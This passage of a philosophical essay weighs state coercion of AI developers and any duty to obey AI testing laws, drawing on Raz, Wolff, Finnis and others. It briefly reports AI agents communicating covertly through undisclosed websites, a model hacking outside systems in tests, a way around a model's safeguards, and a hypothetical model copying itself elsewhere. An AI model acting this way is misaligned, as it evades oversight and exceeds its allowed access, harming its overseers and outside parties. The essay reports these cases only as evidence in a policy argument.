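Hassoun sets a lower standard than Huemer. She thinks coercion may be justified if it is a good way of dealing with the problem, even if the alternative is not a war of all against all. That seems reasonable for a modest fine on a company that hides an incident. But it is too easy to meet as a standard for shutting a company down, because many industries would run better with a little more coercion.

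### Three developers who object

A company that thinks the risk is negligible can't exempt itself by saying so, but it may be right. Before using force on it, the state needs evidence that people outside the dispute can examine, such as tests of the company's own model or incidents involving models of similar ability. Several such incidents occurred in 2026. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication, and that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model hacking outside systems during tests. These incidents are good evidence that companies should have to monitor and contain their agents, but they are much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is coming, and so a much weaker reason to close a company that has had no such incident.

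The American government has already used legal force against a company that disputed the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a 12 June order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too.

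If that was the government's whole case, the order fails two of Wellman's conditions. The benefit was not vital, and switching off one company's models would not stop people from finding the same flaws with another's. Officials may have known more, but they gave the company nothing it could answer. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. A careful company can avoid a fine only when there is a published rule to follow. Anthropic did not oppose all such powers, since Amodei later asked Congress to let the government block releases.

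A small company far behind the frontier is usually a poor target for force. It puts hardly any pressure on the leaders, so slowing it down would do little to slow the race, and a two-month wait could ruin a company with four months of cash. To justify force, the state would need evidence about the particular model, for example that a small system trained on biological data gives serious help with making a dangerous virus, and then it would not matter how far behind the company was in other areas.

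A developer far behind the frontier could still build a dangerous model as the frontier advances. A model two years behind the leaders in 2028 could match the strongest models of 2026. If the 2026 models were dangerous enough to justify force, the 2028 model would be too, unless society had become better at defending itself. A threshold based on what a model can do would therefore remain appropriate for longer than one based on how far its developer is behind the leaders.

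The third developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards. Nobody can recall published weights after an accident, whereas a company can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers. A later fine might deter other companies, but it would not undo the damage. To prevent the harm, the state has to act before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

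The case for forcing a developer to withhold a model's weights would need tests of the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. It would also need a comparison with models that people can already download, since blocking a model that adds little to them would do little to prevent harm. Withholding the weights also burdens people other than the developer, including researchers who want to study the model and hospitals that want to keep patients' data on their own machines. A delay until testers have finished is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent ban on publication.

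### Who has to prove what

Ordinary morality puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force. In the lifeboat case, a passenger uses a gun to make the others bail, and everyone can see the water. People disagree about whether AI poses a comparable danger. If the passengers disagreed about whether the boat was leaking, the one with the gun could order someone to lift the floorboards before deciding whether to make everyone bail. A state could likewise inspect AI developers, and because inspection burdens them little, it needs less evidence than a shutdown.

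A rough calculation shows that an inspection can be justified at a much lower risk of disaster than a delay for testing. Suppose a two-month delay costs a company $200 million, testing would prevent half of all disasters, and a disaster would cost other people $50 billion. The delay then prevents more harm than it causes if the untested model has more than a 0.8% chance of causing a disaster. If the benefit must be five times the cost because the company is unwilling, the chance must exceed 4%. An inspection that costs $2 million and is a tenth as effective as testing meets the same standard if the chance exceeds 0.4%.

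Nobody can estimate these chances so precisely, and much of the relevant evidence is inside the company. A fair division of the burden of proof would require the state to show first that models of this ability can do grave harm, and then the company to show that its own model is reasonably safe. If the company refused to let testers in, officials could hold that against it. The company should not have to prove that a disaster is impossible, because no developer could. But officials should need evidence that a disaster might happen, however large it would be, because otherwise they could justify anything by imagining a bad enough one.

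### OpenAI asks for a rule

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked for binding rules on itself and its competitors. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He wanted Congress to require common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists evaluations before release. OpenAI had published a blueprint for such a law in June. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quotes its prediction that AI's growing role in AI research will "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations."

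OpenAI's public call for a law that Congress hasn't written resembles the consent that Simmons requires, but it does not meet his strict conditions for treating behaviour as unspoken consent. Everyone must understand the behaviour as consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, and refusing must be neither difficult nor too harmful to whoever refuses. The call fails the first condition. Lehane said OpenAI expected to support legislation that substantially raised safety standards, which is not a promise to accept whatever Congress passes.

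The request does weaken one of OpenAI's possible objections. If Congress required the independent assessments that OpenAI asked for, and OpenAI refused to have one, it could not fairly complain that a fine for refusing violated its freedom. Similarly, a resident who asks the city to tax everyone for a subway, herself included, cannot fairly call her own tax bill robbery. She could fairly object if the city taxed only her or spent the money on a stadium. OpenAI could likewise object to a law that covered it alone, because it asked for rules that would also cover its competitors.

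Even this effect may not last, because a company can change its mind. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the California bills that it endorsed in the same statement. Unlike a promise, a policy position does not bind the company if it changes its mind again.

OpenAI cannot consent to rules on its rivals' behalf, and their silence would not count as consent either. The philosopher Lea Brilmayer illustrates why with a board meeting. If the chair proposes a date for the next meeting and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it. If a window washer proposes the date, their silence doesn't count as agreement, because he had no standing to ask. OpenAI likewise has no standing to propose rules on Meta's behalf. Meta did sign September's voluntary White House accord, but it did not agree to pay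 fines. Without consent, force against an unwilling rival has to be justified by the danger of AI development.

OpenAI's request is some evidence that voluntary restraint falls short, since the company has seen how well its own promises work, but OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome. Critics close to the White House suspect regulatory capture here too, according to NDTV. Lehane tries to meet this objection by limiting the rules to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. He also says frontier safety policy should not become a way of restricting open models. But an established company has most reason to fear a competitor that is about to catch up, and that competitor would fall under the rules just as it became a threat. The rules could still be justified, but legislators have reason to judge the danger for themselves.

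### Making a law and enforcing it

A state that may make a testing rule still needs a separate justification for fining anyone who breaks it. Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, argues that the right to enforce does not automatically come with the right to legislate, although most people assume it does. Law can change what people ought to do without threatening them. Enforcement always hurts some innocent people, even when every official is honest, because courts and inspectors make mistakes. A state therefore has to show that force would solve a worse problem than it would create, which requires evidence about how people behave.

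Many innocent companies could suffer if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a safety test catches 90% of those but also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The test would stop 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so about 84% of the blocked models would be safe. That could be acceptable if failing the test led to a month of further checks, but it would be very hard to defend if failing led to a permanent ban.

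Hughes discusses a problem much like the one AI developers face. A government asks businesses in a highly competitive market to pay a tax, with no penalty for refusing. If a few don't pay, they can undercut the rest, and it becomes unreasonable to expect the others to pay. Hughes points out that instead of using force, the government could collect the tax in instalments and publish who has paid. A regulator could similarly have companies test their models in stages and announce when each company finishes a stage.

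These announcements might be enough in an assurance problem, but probably not in a prisoner's dilemma. A company tempted to release early might hold back out of concern for its reputation, which Hughes rightly counts as a real motive, but its managers might think that customers would soon forget.

Hughes also argues that honest disagreement is not enough to justify force, even if the state is right somewhat more often than the people who disobey. When the dissenters are right, the state wrongs them in every citizen's name, which he thinks is arguably worse than leaving a private wrong alone. His example is activists who release certain intelligent animals from captivity, in a society that disagrees about whether people may keep them. If he is right, Kavka's well-meaning developers would need a way to settle their disputes, but not necessarily one backed by force.

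His argument assumes that the private wrongs are no more serious than the state's own mistakes. That is plausible for the animals but doubtful for the most capable AI models. Wrongly delaying a safe model costs its developer two months of sales and may deny some patients a treatment. Wrongly allowing a dangerous one could kill far more people, and nobody could compensate the dead. If the evidence shows a difference of that size, honest disagreement does not rule out force.

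Hughes wants a state to find out how well people comply without penalties before it imposes any. The state could safely test this with incident reports by requiring them for a year, naming the companies that failed to file, and adding fines only if too many ignored the rule. It could not run the same test with a model that helps people make weapons, because a single company's refusal might cause a disaster. The state would need the power to stop that model's release from the first day.

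## Whether solving the problem creates a duty to obey

Suppose the law requires 60 days of outside testing before a new model goes on sale, and one company could falsify its records and release its model on day 50 without anyone finding out. Congress may have been right to pass the law and to punish companies caught breaking it, but it doesn't follow that a company that expects to get away with it has a duty to wait.

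### Wolff's objection

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that no ordinary law could create a duty to obey it. He starts from the idea that people who can reason about their choices are responsible for them, and he thinks this responsibility obliges them to work out for themselves what they ought to do. In his view, they can learn from others only as one mathematician learns from another, by following the proof and seeing that it works. They should not take moral conclusions on trust, the way people take an explorer's word about places they will never see.

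Wolff defines authority as the right to be obeyed, and obeying someone means doing what they say because they say it. Anyone who obeys has stopped judging the matter for herself, so any duty to obey conflicts with the duty to judge. The one exception he finds is a community in which everyone votes on every law and one vote can defeat it. Six developers could therefore bind themselves to a waiting period by voting for it unanimously, but Congress could not bind them to one.

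Wolff's anarchist still has many reasons to comply with laws. Suppose a ship is sinking and everyone is following the captain's orders about the lifeboats. A passenger may decide to follow them too, because confusion would be dangerous. In Wolff's terms, she complies with the captain but does not obey him, since she would do the same if everyone were following another passenger's orders instead.

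A developer in an assurance problem is in much the same position as this passenger. Once its rivals are waiting 60 days, it has a good reason to wait too, and it would have the same reason if a trade association had picked the number. If Wolff is right, a law could solve the developers' problem completely without giving Congress any authority over them, so showing that the law works is not enough to establish a duty to obey it.

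Companies would find Wolff's argument awkward to use. A company can reason about right and wrong only through its managers and staff, so the duty to judge belongs to them. An engineer who thinks a model needs more testing but ships it because her manager told her to has given up her judgement as much as a manager who defers to Congress. Wolff also admits that it can be reasonable to defer to a doctor, and wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to.

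### Raz's answer

Joseph Raz developed a theory of when it makes sense to defer to someone else. He called it the service conception because it holds that an authority has to serve the people it directs. The theory combines three claims.

The *normal justification thesis* is that A normally has authority over B if B would probably act better on the reasons B already has by treating A's directives as binding than by weighing those reasons directly.

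According to the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Developers already have reason not to endanger people, so Congress can base a waiting period on that reason. Congress would violate the thesis if it made developers wait so that a senator's friends had time to buy shares, because developers had no reason of their own to wait for that.

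According to the *pre-emption thesis*, an authoritative directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. If Congress considered the drawbacks of delay when it set a 60-day wait before release, a company that treats those same drawbacks as a reason to release on day 50 counts them twice.

Raz can reply to Wolff that someone who judges for herself may notice that she judges certain things badly. A doctor who knows she can't be objective about her own child sends him to a colleague, which is still her decision, made for a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a blunter version of the reply, on which people have no duty to judge everything for themselves. On this version, what matters is that they act on the right reasons, even if somebody else identified them.

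Some critics think it irrational to follow a rule when the facts of the case count against it. But people who have to examine every case for exceptions are back to weighing all the reasons. Raz answers that people should look only for clear mistakes. If the testing law required a company to keep a model running while it was copying itself onto other people's computers, the company should switch it off. If the engineers merely think that 52 days would have been enough, the company should wait until day 60.

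Raz considered the ability to secure coordination a major source of political legitimacy, and perhaps the main one. People often can't tell whether enough others will join an effort to make it worthwhile, and they may find it convenient to conclude that too few will. *The Obligation to Obey* (Raz, 1985) gives the example of a beauty spot that visitors are ruining with barbecues. So many people barbecue there that one person abstaining makes no difference. Then the government bans barbecues except in a few places, and because the ban might reverse the trend, each visitor acquires a duty to obey it. Similarly, a developer that had no reason to delay while everyone was racing may acquire one when a law makes its rivals likely to delay too.

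### Where the regulator has authority

Raz's test can give different answers about the same developer and the same regulator. Suppose a developer knows its own model far better than the regulator does and stands to lose a lot of money if the model turns out to be unsafe. The developer cannot see its rivals' plans, but the regulator receives reports from all of them.

| Question | Who would judge it better? | Does the regulator have authority over the developer? |
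|---|---|---|
| How long should every developer wait before release? | The regulator | Yes |
| Is this model safe enough to release? | The developer knows more but has a stake in the answer | Often, if the rule sets only a minimum |
| How should the developer repair a fault? | The developer | Usually not |
| Should it build products for scientists or for schoolchildren? | Possibly an outsider, but the choice belongs to the developer | No |

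The second question is the hardest, because a company can know more than the regulator and still make worse decisions. Suppose the company's engineers would spot 90% of dangerous faults and the regulator's testers only 70%. If managers in a hurry override half of the engineers' warnings, the company acts on just 45% of the faults and would do better by accepting the testers' verdict. It does better on its own only if its managers override fewer than about 22% of the warnings. (These figures ignore false alarms, which could tip the balance either way.)

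The company can also combine the two judgements. If a rule bars the sale of any model until it passes the regulator's test, the company can still wait longer when its own engineers are worried. Suppose its managers override only one warning in ten, so that the company catches 81% of faults by itself. If it also treats the regulator's test as binding, and the two groups miss faults independently, it would catch about 94%. So even a company that judges its own models better than the regulator does can have reason to accept a minimum standard. It has much less reason to accept an order to repair a fault in a particular way, because that would replace its engineers' judgement with a worse one.

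Raz says something similar about medicines. If he were the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals, the law would have no authority over him on their safety. It might still have authority over him on other matters, such as how to label the bottles, because pharmacists rely on everyone using the same labels.

The last row of the table reflects a limit Raz placed on his own test. He held that people sometimes ought to decide for themselves even if they decide less well. A friend might pick a better present for a man's mother, but it may matter more that he chooses it himself. A company's choice of what to build seems to be this kind of decision, as long as the product does not endanger anyone.

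Some rules forbid what people should avoid anyway, so the question of obedience hardly arises. Raz would be insulted by the suggestion that he refrains from murder out of respect for the law. Likewise, a developer shouldn't need a law to stop it from releasing a model that gives serious help with weapons, and a company that held back only because of the law would deserve little credit. The law still matters because it deters companies that don't care about the harm and reassures those that do, but it can do this by threatening penalties, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey.

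On Raz's view, authority therefore varies with the subject and the developer. A start-up with three safety engineers has more reason to defer than a laboratory with three hundred. The law claims to bind all developers equally, whatever the subject, so Raz thinks it claims more authority than it has.

A company also has to be able to tell which decisions it should leave to the regulator. Raz requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises his theory for this condition. The condition can be hard for AI developers to meet, because the managers who override the most warnings may be the ones most convinced of their own caution. They would need outside evidence, such as how many dangerous faults other people had found in models the company had called safe.

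In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Stephen Darwall (2011) objects that a person can do better by following someone's instructions without owing them obedience. In his example, a client would make more money by following her financial adviser's instructions, but if she ignores them, the adviser has no standing to demand that she comply. Darwall therefore argues that Raz's thesis gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Raz replied that a person can have the power to create duties for others without having a right to their obedience. A developer could then have a duty to wait without owing it to the regulator. This seems tolerable for AI, since the people endangered by an early release have the strongest complaint about it.

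### The farmer and the river

The barbecue ban matters because of what it leads other visitors to do. Raz started from a similar thought in a 1979 passage about river pollution, which Finnis quotes and attacks. Raz argued that if enough people refrain from polluting a river, it will be clean, and each person has a moral reason to contribute. He accepted that law can help by making clear what each person has to do and penalising those who don't. But he held that the reason to take part comes entirely from the fact that people are cooperating. It "matters not at all" whether they do so because of a law, because enthusiasts persuaded them or because the practice grew up by itself.

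Finnis thinks Raz has assumed that everyone wants clean rivers. He imagines a riverside farmer who honestly believes the clean-up is a mistake. It will cost the farmer money and burden export industries whose foreign competitors face no such rules. A publicity campaign gives him no sufficient reason to stop polluting, and neither does seeing his neighbours stop, since he thinks they are misguided too.

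Once the legislature bans pollution, the farmer can reason differently. The law protects his buildings, makes his customers pay their bills and supports the price of his crops. Other people bear burdens, some unwillingly, so that he can have these benefits. He also thinks that votes by elected representatives are a fair way to settle national questions, and when his side wins, he expects the losers to comply. So he should comply now, even though he could pollute in secret and still thinks the ban is bad for him and for the country.

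Finnis calls the law a "seamless web" because its subjects may not choose which parts to obey. A publicity campaign can't bind the farmer in the same way, because it doesn't protect his barn or make anyone pay for his wheat. The law can also settle which of several schemes people will follow, whereas a campaign would only add another opinion. Finnis thinks people have good reason to let the law do this, because it can act quickly and clearly and apply the chosen scheme to everyone, including free-riders, through fair procedures.

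Finnis can use this to answer companies that deny having any shared interest in a safety scheme. The interest that the farmer shares with his neighbours can be the fair and regular working of the legal system itself, rather than clean water.

In a reply in the same issue of the journal, Raz accuses Finnis of arguing in a circle. The law does present itself as a seamless web, but that gives people a reason to treat it as one only if they already have a duty to obey it. Raz also points out that lawmakers make mistakes, so a farmer who accepts a general duty to obey will follow them both when they are right about rivers and when they are wrong about how to treat pensioners or the mentally ill. Bias and temptation distort human judgement, which is sometimes a reason to defer to the authorities and sometimes a reason not to.

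Raz agrees that people should obey a law when it gets them to cooperate and they otherwise would not. But he then imagines the river ten years later. If everyone now keeps it clean, the farmer should too, but because the others do. If everyone has forgotten the law and the river is filthy, his obeying it would achieve nothing. Since the law is the same in both cases, Raz concludes that the farmer's reason to keep the river clean comes from the shared practice of doing so.

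Duke (2013) thinks Raz's objections to Finnis succeed if the common good is only a means to the good of individuals. He thinks Finnis would have a stronger case if Finnis consistently treated the common good as part of what makes each person's life go well. This argument might apply to the people who run an AI company, but it is harder to see how it could apply to the company itself.

### A developer in the farmer's place

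A frontier developer could make nearly the same complaints as the farmer. It may think that 60 days of testing is far too long and that its foreign competitors will use the time to catch up. But courts enforce its contracts, the police keep intruders out of its data centres, and trade-secret law stops an engineer from taking its best ideas to a rival. American limits on chip exports also hold back some of those foreign competitors. If the developer expects others to obey these laws when they would rather not, it seems unfair for it to ignore the testing law.

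The company might answer that it already pays for these benefits through its taxes, and that releasing a model early takes nothing from the people who stay out of its data centres. That is a reasonable reply to the broad argument, which appeals to the whole legal system, but a narrower argument about this one rule is harder to answer.

The principle of fairness holds that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a reasonably just joint scheme, anyone who benefits has to contribute a fair share. Nozick objected with the example of neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker. He argued that someone who has enjoyed the broadcasts but never asked for them doesn't have to give up a day to run one, and concluded that people owe a contribution only if they have in some sense accepted the benefit. Defenders of the principle reply that some benefits, such as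 basic security, are so important that people owe a contribution whether or not they accepted them.

A company that thinks the danger is imaginary can fairly say that the safety its rivals' testing provides is, like Nozick's loudspeaker, a benefit it never asked for. But by releasing on day 50, the company also gains ten days of sales without competition from rivals who are still testing. It chooses to take that benefit, which exists only because the others are obeying the rule, so in Nozick's own terms it has accepted something from them.

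Fairness still doesn't create a duty to obey every detail of the law. It requires a fair share, and the law may demand more or less than that. Raz adds that an act cannot be unfair if it harms nobody and doesn't interfere with any public good. For example, a company that files its test results in the wrong typeface breaks the rule without taking advantage of anyone.

Raz's point about the river ten years later also applies differently to AI. A testing rule may need revising every year as models change, and each revision reopens the question of which tests everyone will use. This favours Finnis, because custom has little time to replace the law. But tests also go out of date. If a test from 2026 no longer detects anything useful in 2028 and every other company ignores it, running it benefits nobody. Raz seems to have the stronger argument about laws in general, and Finnis about a new rule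 that a company's rivals are actually following.

### When one company's compliance may not matter

Most laws don't need everyone's obedience to work, which makes it hard to explain why any one person must obey. If millions of people pay their taxes, one person who doesn't will make no visible difference to what the government can do. Christopher Wellman defends the use of force with a rescue argument, but he admits that the argument can't by itself explain why each citizen has to obey.

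The difficulty is much smaller when there are only a few developers. In the earlier example of five developers, where one going fast spoils the result for the rest, there was about a 66% chance that a company's four rivals would all go carefully, leaving the outcome to the company's own choice. With 50 developers and the same level of trust, the chance that all of a company's rivals go carefully falls below 1%. The leading developers therefore can't easily claim as an excuse that their own conduct makes no difference.

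A company has a better excuse for breaking the rule when a rival has already broken it. If one rival has released early and restarted the race, a second company that waits may lose customers without slowing the race. Its position is like that of a visitor to the beauty spot before the ban, when so many people were having barbecues that one more did no harm. Whether the excuse is good depends on the danger, because testing can still find a fault in the company's own model that could hurt people whatever its rivals have done.

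Philosophers give two reasons why small developers might have a duty to obey even though their choices matter less. Wellman appeals to the principle of fairness, which holds that free riding is wrong even if the scheme would have succeeded anyway. Other philosophers think people have a duty to do their part in a scheme that meets a morally urgent need, whether or not their part changes the result. Without some such duty, each person could correctly say that her contribution made no difference, even if the scheme collapsed because too few people contributed.

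Breaking a law openly can also do damage by setting a bad example. Raz thinks that someone who opposes nuclear power should not illegally block the road to a building site, because other people will learn that they can force the government to give in. A leading laboratory that publicly defied a testing law could do similar damage. This reason to obey does not depend on the regulator being right about testing, but it doesn't apply to a company that falsifies its records and is sure nobody will find out.

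The small number of AI developers strengthens their reason to comply more than it strengthens the case for authority. A company that can see how much depends on its own choice has a reason to wait that it can work out for itself, as did the passenger in Wolff's example.

### Helping in some other way

Simmons, the consent theorist, accepts that people may have a duty to support good institutions but denies that this gives any particular institution a claim on them. Amnesty International protects human rights, and its work would go better if everyone paid it a subscription, but it can't demand one from people who never joined. They can do their share of good through a different charity. Similarly, a developer might say it takes safety seriously but prefers to support it by funding research or by following an industry body's standard instead of the government's.

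The usual reply is that a state chooses between several acceptable sets of rules, as well as promoting justice as a charity might. Treating other people justly then means following the set it chose. If the law gives a field to one neighbour, the other can't make up for ploughing it by giving to the poor.

This reply works well for a common waiting period. Suppose a company releases ten days early, makes $30 million and gives all of it to safety research. The money may do a great deal of good, but it cannot replace what the company's rivals needed, which was to know when it would release its model. The company has still taken customers from rivals that waited, and those rivals will be less willing to wait next time.

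Simmons's point is stronger against rules that only require a contribution. If the law made each developer spend $50 million on research at a government institute, a company that spent the same amount on equally good research elsewhere could plausibly claim to have done its share. The government might still have good reasons to prefer its own institute, such as being able to check the results. But other developers would have lost little, because their plans did not depend on where the money went.

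### Weighing the rule against other reasons

Even if a developer ought to contribute to a common effort, this may only give it one more reason to weigh against others. Leslie Green and Raz have both made this objection to theories that base a duty to obey on the good that obedience does. Suppose a company values waiting until day 60 at $100 million, including the effect on its rivals' trust. It also thinks that releasing on day 50 would do $120 million worth of good for its customers and their patients. If the common good gives it only an ordinary reason to wait, the company should release on day 50. A pre-emptive reason to wait would exclude the $120 million from the company's decision.

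Raz can supply the missing step with his own test, which depends on how well the company weighs such things. A company with a model ready to sell is likely to overestimate the good that an early release would do. Suppose similar companies have typically overestimated it by half. The true figure would then be nearer $80 million, and the company would do better to follow the rule than to rely on its own calculation. But in that case the rule replaces the company's own reasons because the company judges them badly, and the importance of the common effort would not have been enough by itself.

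The need for coordination may also partly explain why solving the problem would create a duty to obey. If every developer recalculates on day 50 whether the rule is still worth following, none of them can be sure what the others will do, and the rule no longer solves the problem Congress passed it to solve. Each developer therefore has a reason to be the kind of company that doesn't recalculate. This reason applies even to a company with excellent judgement, if its rivals can see how it behaves. It is weaker for a company that could cheat in secret, because its rivals would still believe it was complying.

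Some philosophers doubt that solving coordination problems requires so much deference. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) argues that people who need to solve such problems, even in the wide sense, may not need an authority of Raz's kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) describes a milder alternative, on which a duty creates only a presumption against acting on competing reasons. A person can set the presumption aside if she has good enough grounds for believing the case is exceptional.

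A presumption in favor of obeying seems to be enough for a testing rule. If an epidemic breaks out on day 50 and health officials ask for a model that can help contain it, the company has a strong case for supplying it to them early. It can tell its rivals and the regulator what it is doing, and it need not offer the model to anyone else. A company that merely expects a profitable ten days from releasing early has no comparable case, and it would be reluctant to explain its reasons to its rivals.

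## Reasons to obey that do not depend on what the rule says

If a company waits 60 days before releasing a model only because Congress chose 60, and would have waited 45 if Congress had chosen 45, its reason for waiting is content-independent, meaning that it does not depend on the merits of waiting. This matters when lawmakers change a rule or get one wrong, because a reason that depends on the merits can disappear while the law stays in force.

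### Commands, promises and laws

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed the idea in *Essays on Bentham* (1982). In a passage that Sciaraffa quotes in *On Content-Independent Reasons* (2008), Hart observes that a commander may order different people to do things that have nothing in common, and still intend each order to be a reason for doing what it requires. Most reasons depend more closely on what the action is. The health benefits of exercise, for example, are a reason to exercise but not to peel potatoes, whereas a sergeant's order can be a reason to do either.

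Valentini's *The Content-independence of Political Obligation* describes a driver fined for running a red light when nobody was around. The driver asks for one good reason why he should have stopped, and the traffic warden answers that it was the law. That is a good reason only if the law can matter morally even when stopping benefits nobody.

The driver could have obeyed the law without stopping out of respect for it. Valentini points out that someone who pays her full tax bill only because she fears getting caught has not disobeyed. On this view, people have a duty to do what the law requires because it is the law, but they may fulfil that duty from any motive. Wolff has a stricter idea of obedience, on which people obey only if they act because someone told them to.

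Hart left it unclear what the reason is independent of. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, answers by comparing a command to a container. The content is the action that the speaker commands, and the container is the command itself, including who gave it. If a parent tells a child to go to bed, the child should go. If the parent says "Eat your peas" instead, the content has changed, but the child has just as much reason to obey. If a stranger tells the child to go to bed, the content is the same as in the first case, but the child has no reason to obey. So a reason is content-independent if changing the content changes what the person has reason to do, but not whether she has a reason or how strong it is.

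Adams was partly responding to the philosopher P. Markwick, who objected that nearly all reasons are content-independent. For example, if an action would cause unnecessary suffering, that is a reason not to do it, whatever the action is. According to Adams, Sciaraffa thought the idea of content-independence was useful but that philosophers should stop defining it in terms of content. Adams keeps content in the definition and applies it only to reasons that involve something like a command, a promise or a request. Unnecessary suffering is not a message with content, so the distinction does not apply to it.

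Flanigan (2019), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, accepts Markwick's point that legal reasons are not special in this respect. He argues that the important question is which facts create the reason. He imagines that Moses's tablets only record what God has already forbidden. The Israelites then have a reason not to kill, but the writing on the tablets does not create it. Similarly, a law against releasing a model that gives serious help with weapons mostly records a duty that developers already had. A law that sets the waiting period at 60 days may create a new duty, if something about the law, such as who passed it or what it achieves, gives it moral force.

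A content-independent reason to obey can exist without any authority. Flanigan notes that a threat gives its target a reason to do whatever the threatener demands. Adams adds that the strength of this reason depends on the threatened penalty, since hardly anyone would hand over a wallet to avoid a weak poke in the arm. A $10 million fine therefore gives a company the same financial reason to obey a foolish rule as a sensible one, but it does not show that the company has a duty to obey either.

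### Klosko's doubt

The political philosopher George Klosko doubts that political obligations are content-independent. If people had to obey every law whatever it required, they would have to obey monstrous ones, and Klosko thinks this conflicts with the idea of limited government. Adams agrees that people have no duty to obey monstrous laws. If the United States repealed the constitutional amendment that abolished slavery, nobody would have a duty to obey laws that supported slave owners, clearly because of what those laws required.

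Adams nevertheless thinks a law's content affects the duty to obey it only indirectly. A government that legalised slavery would show such terrible judgement that it would lose its authority, much as a doctor who negligently killed a patient would lose other patients' trust. Its later laws would not bind people either. A slightly unjust law does not have this effect, so people may still have a duty to obey it.

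This seems to release people from too much. A Congress that ordered AI companies to hide deadly faults might still be good at setting standards for electrical plugs. Adams recognises that the details need working out and suggests that the damage extends only as far as the loss of trust. Valentini's simpler answer is that immoral content can prevent a duty from arising, even if good content isn't what creates duties in other cases. A mafioso who promises another to commit a horrible crime has no duty to do it, but someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch has a duty because she promised, even if lunch turns out not to be such a good idea. Klosko is right that any duty to obey the law must have limits, but within those limits it could still be content-independent.

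### What solving a coordination problem can justify

Valentini proposes a test for theories of why people should obey the law. In the test, we take a law that satisfies the theory and change what it requires to something else that is morally permissible, leaving everything else the same. If the theory's reason for obeying disappears, it was not a reason to obey the law just because it is the law.

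She argues that Raz's theory, on which an authority must help people act better on the reasons they already have, fails this test. Suppose Sam ought to pay $20,000 in tax but would arrive at $22,000 if he worked it out himself. He does better by following the law if it requires $20,000, but by following his own calculation if lawmakers change the figure to $23,000.

A defender of Raz can reply that the law has authority over a whole subject, such as taxation or the safety of medicines, and so binds people even when a rule within that subject is mistaken. Valentini objects that nobody has a principled way to divide up subjects. Someone who knows a lot about two particular drugs could treat them as a separate subject. A developer that specialises in biology could do the same with tests for biological risks.

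But Sam's case doesn't involve coordination. He ought to pay $20,000 whatever the law requires, so changing the legal figure only moves it closer to or further from the right amount. When people need to coordinate, a new law can also change what they ought to do. If Congress chooses a wait of 45 days instead of 60, and a company's rivals all switch to 45, the company needs to wait 45 days too.

Coordination therefore gives people a reason to follow whichever of several workable rules lawmakers adopt. Several speed limits would be reasonable on the same road, but, as Flanigan points out, drivers have reason to travel at roughly the same speed, and on many American highways the legal limit is 55 miles an hour.

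The reason to obey lasts only while the rule's content solves a real problem and enough people follow the rule. Flanigan gives the example of a country where the law requires people to drive on the left but everyone drives on the right. A driver there has most reason to keep right, and plausibly no reason to keep left. The law's content is fine, since the law would work well if people followed it.

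This reason depends so heavily on what other people do that it may seem to have little to do with the law. Raz argued this about the clean river, and a motoring club could have created the same reason for drivers. Flanigan replies that the law can help explain the reason even if something else could have created it. In the United States, the law is what keeps drivers on the right, so it is part of why each of them should keep right.

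Adams and Flanigan would classify this reason differently. Adams denies that content-independence comes in degrees, and by his definition a reason depends on content if it would disappear when the law set a bad enough number. Flanigan counts the reason as content-independent because the law's success in solving the problem helps to create it. They could still agree about what a driver or a developer should do. But anyone who says that coordination gives companies a content-independent reason to obey should add that the reason holds only for rules within a certain range.

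If consent or democratic procedure can create a duty to obey at all, that duty covers a much wider range of rules. Someone who has agreed to follow a committee's decisions has agreed to follow even the ones she dislikes, and a fair vote is still fair when the majority chooses badly. Valentini concludes that both theories pass her test, but she does not claim that either shows that people have a duty to obey.

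### Three changes to AI rules

Changing what three possible AI rules require shows how far coordination gives a company a reason to obey a rule whatever it says. In each case, suppose the same legislature makes the change and the company's rivals follow the new rule as well as they followed the old one.

Suppose that several developers use the same security software, and the state shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 10. When one developer finds a fault in the software, the others need to know before they release their next models, so each waits until the deadline has passed before assuming that nobody has found anything. A report on day 12 gave rivals enough warning under the old rule, but now they may have gone ahead with their releases on day 10. A company therefore still has a coordination-based reason to meet the deadline after the change, even if it thinks 15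 days was better.

A report written in ten days may contain more guesses than one written in fifteen, so changing the deadline may slightly weaken or strengthen the reason to obey it. That reason would disappear if the deadline were one hour, because engineers would hardly know what had happened, or two years, because the warning would come too late.

**A training threshold of 10^26 operations becomes 10^25.** The FRONTIER Act, the House bill described earlier, uses the higher figure. Suppose that every developer above the threshold has to wait for two months of outside testing. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten changes who has to wait, as well as the number in the rule.

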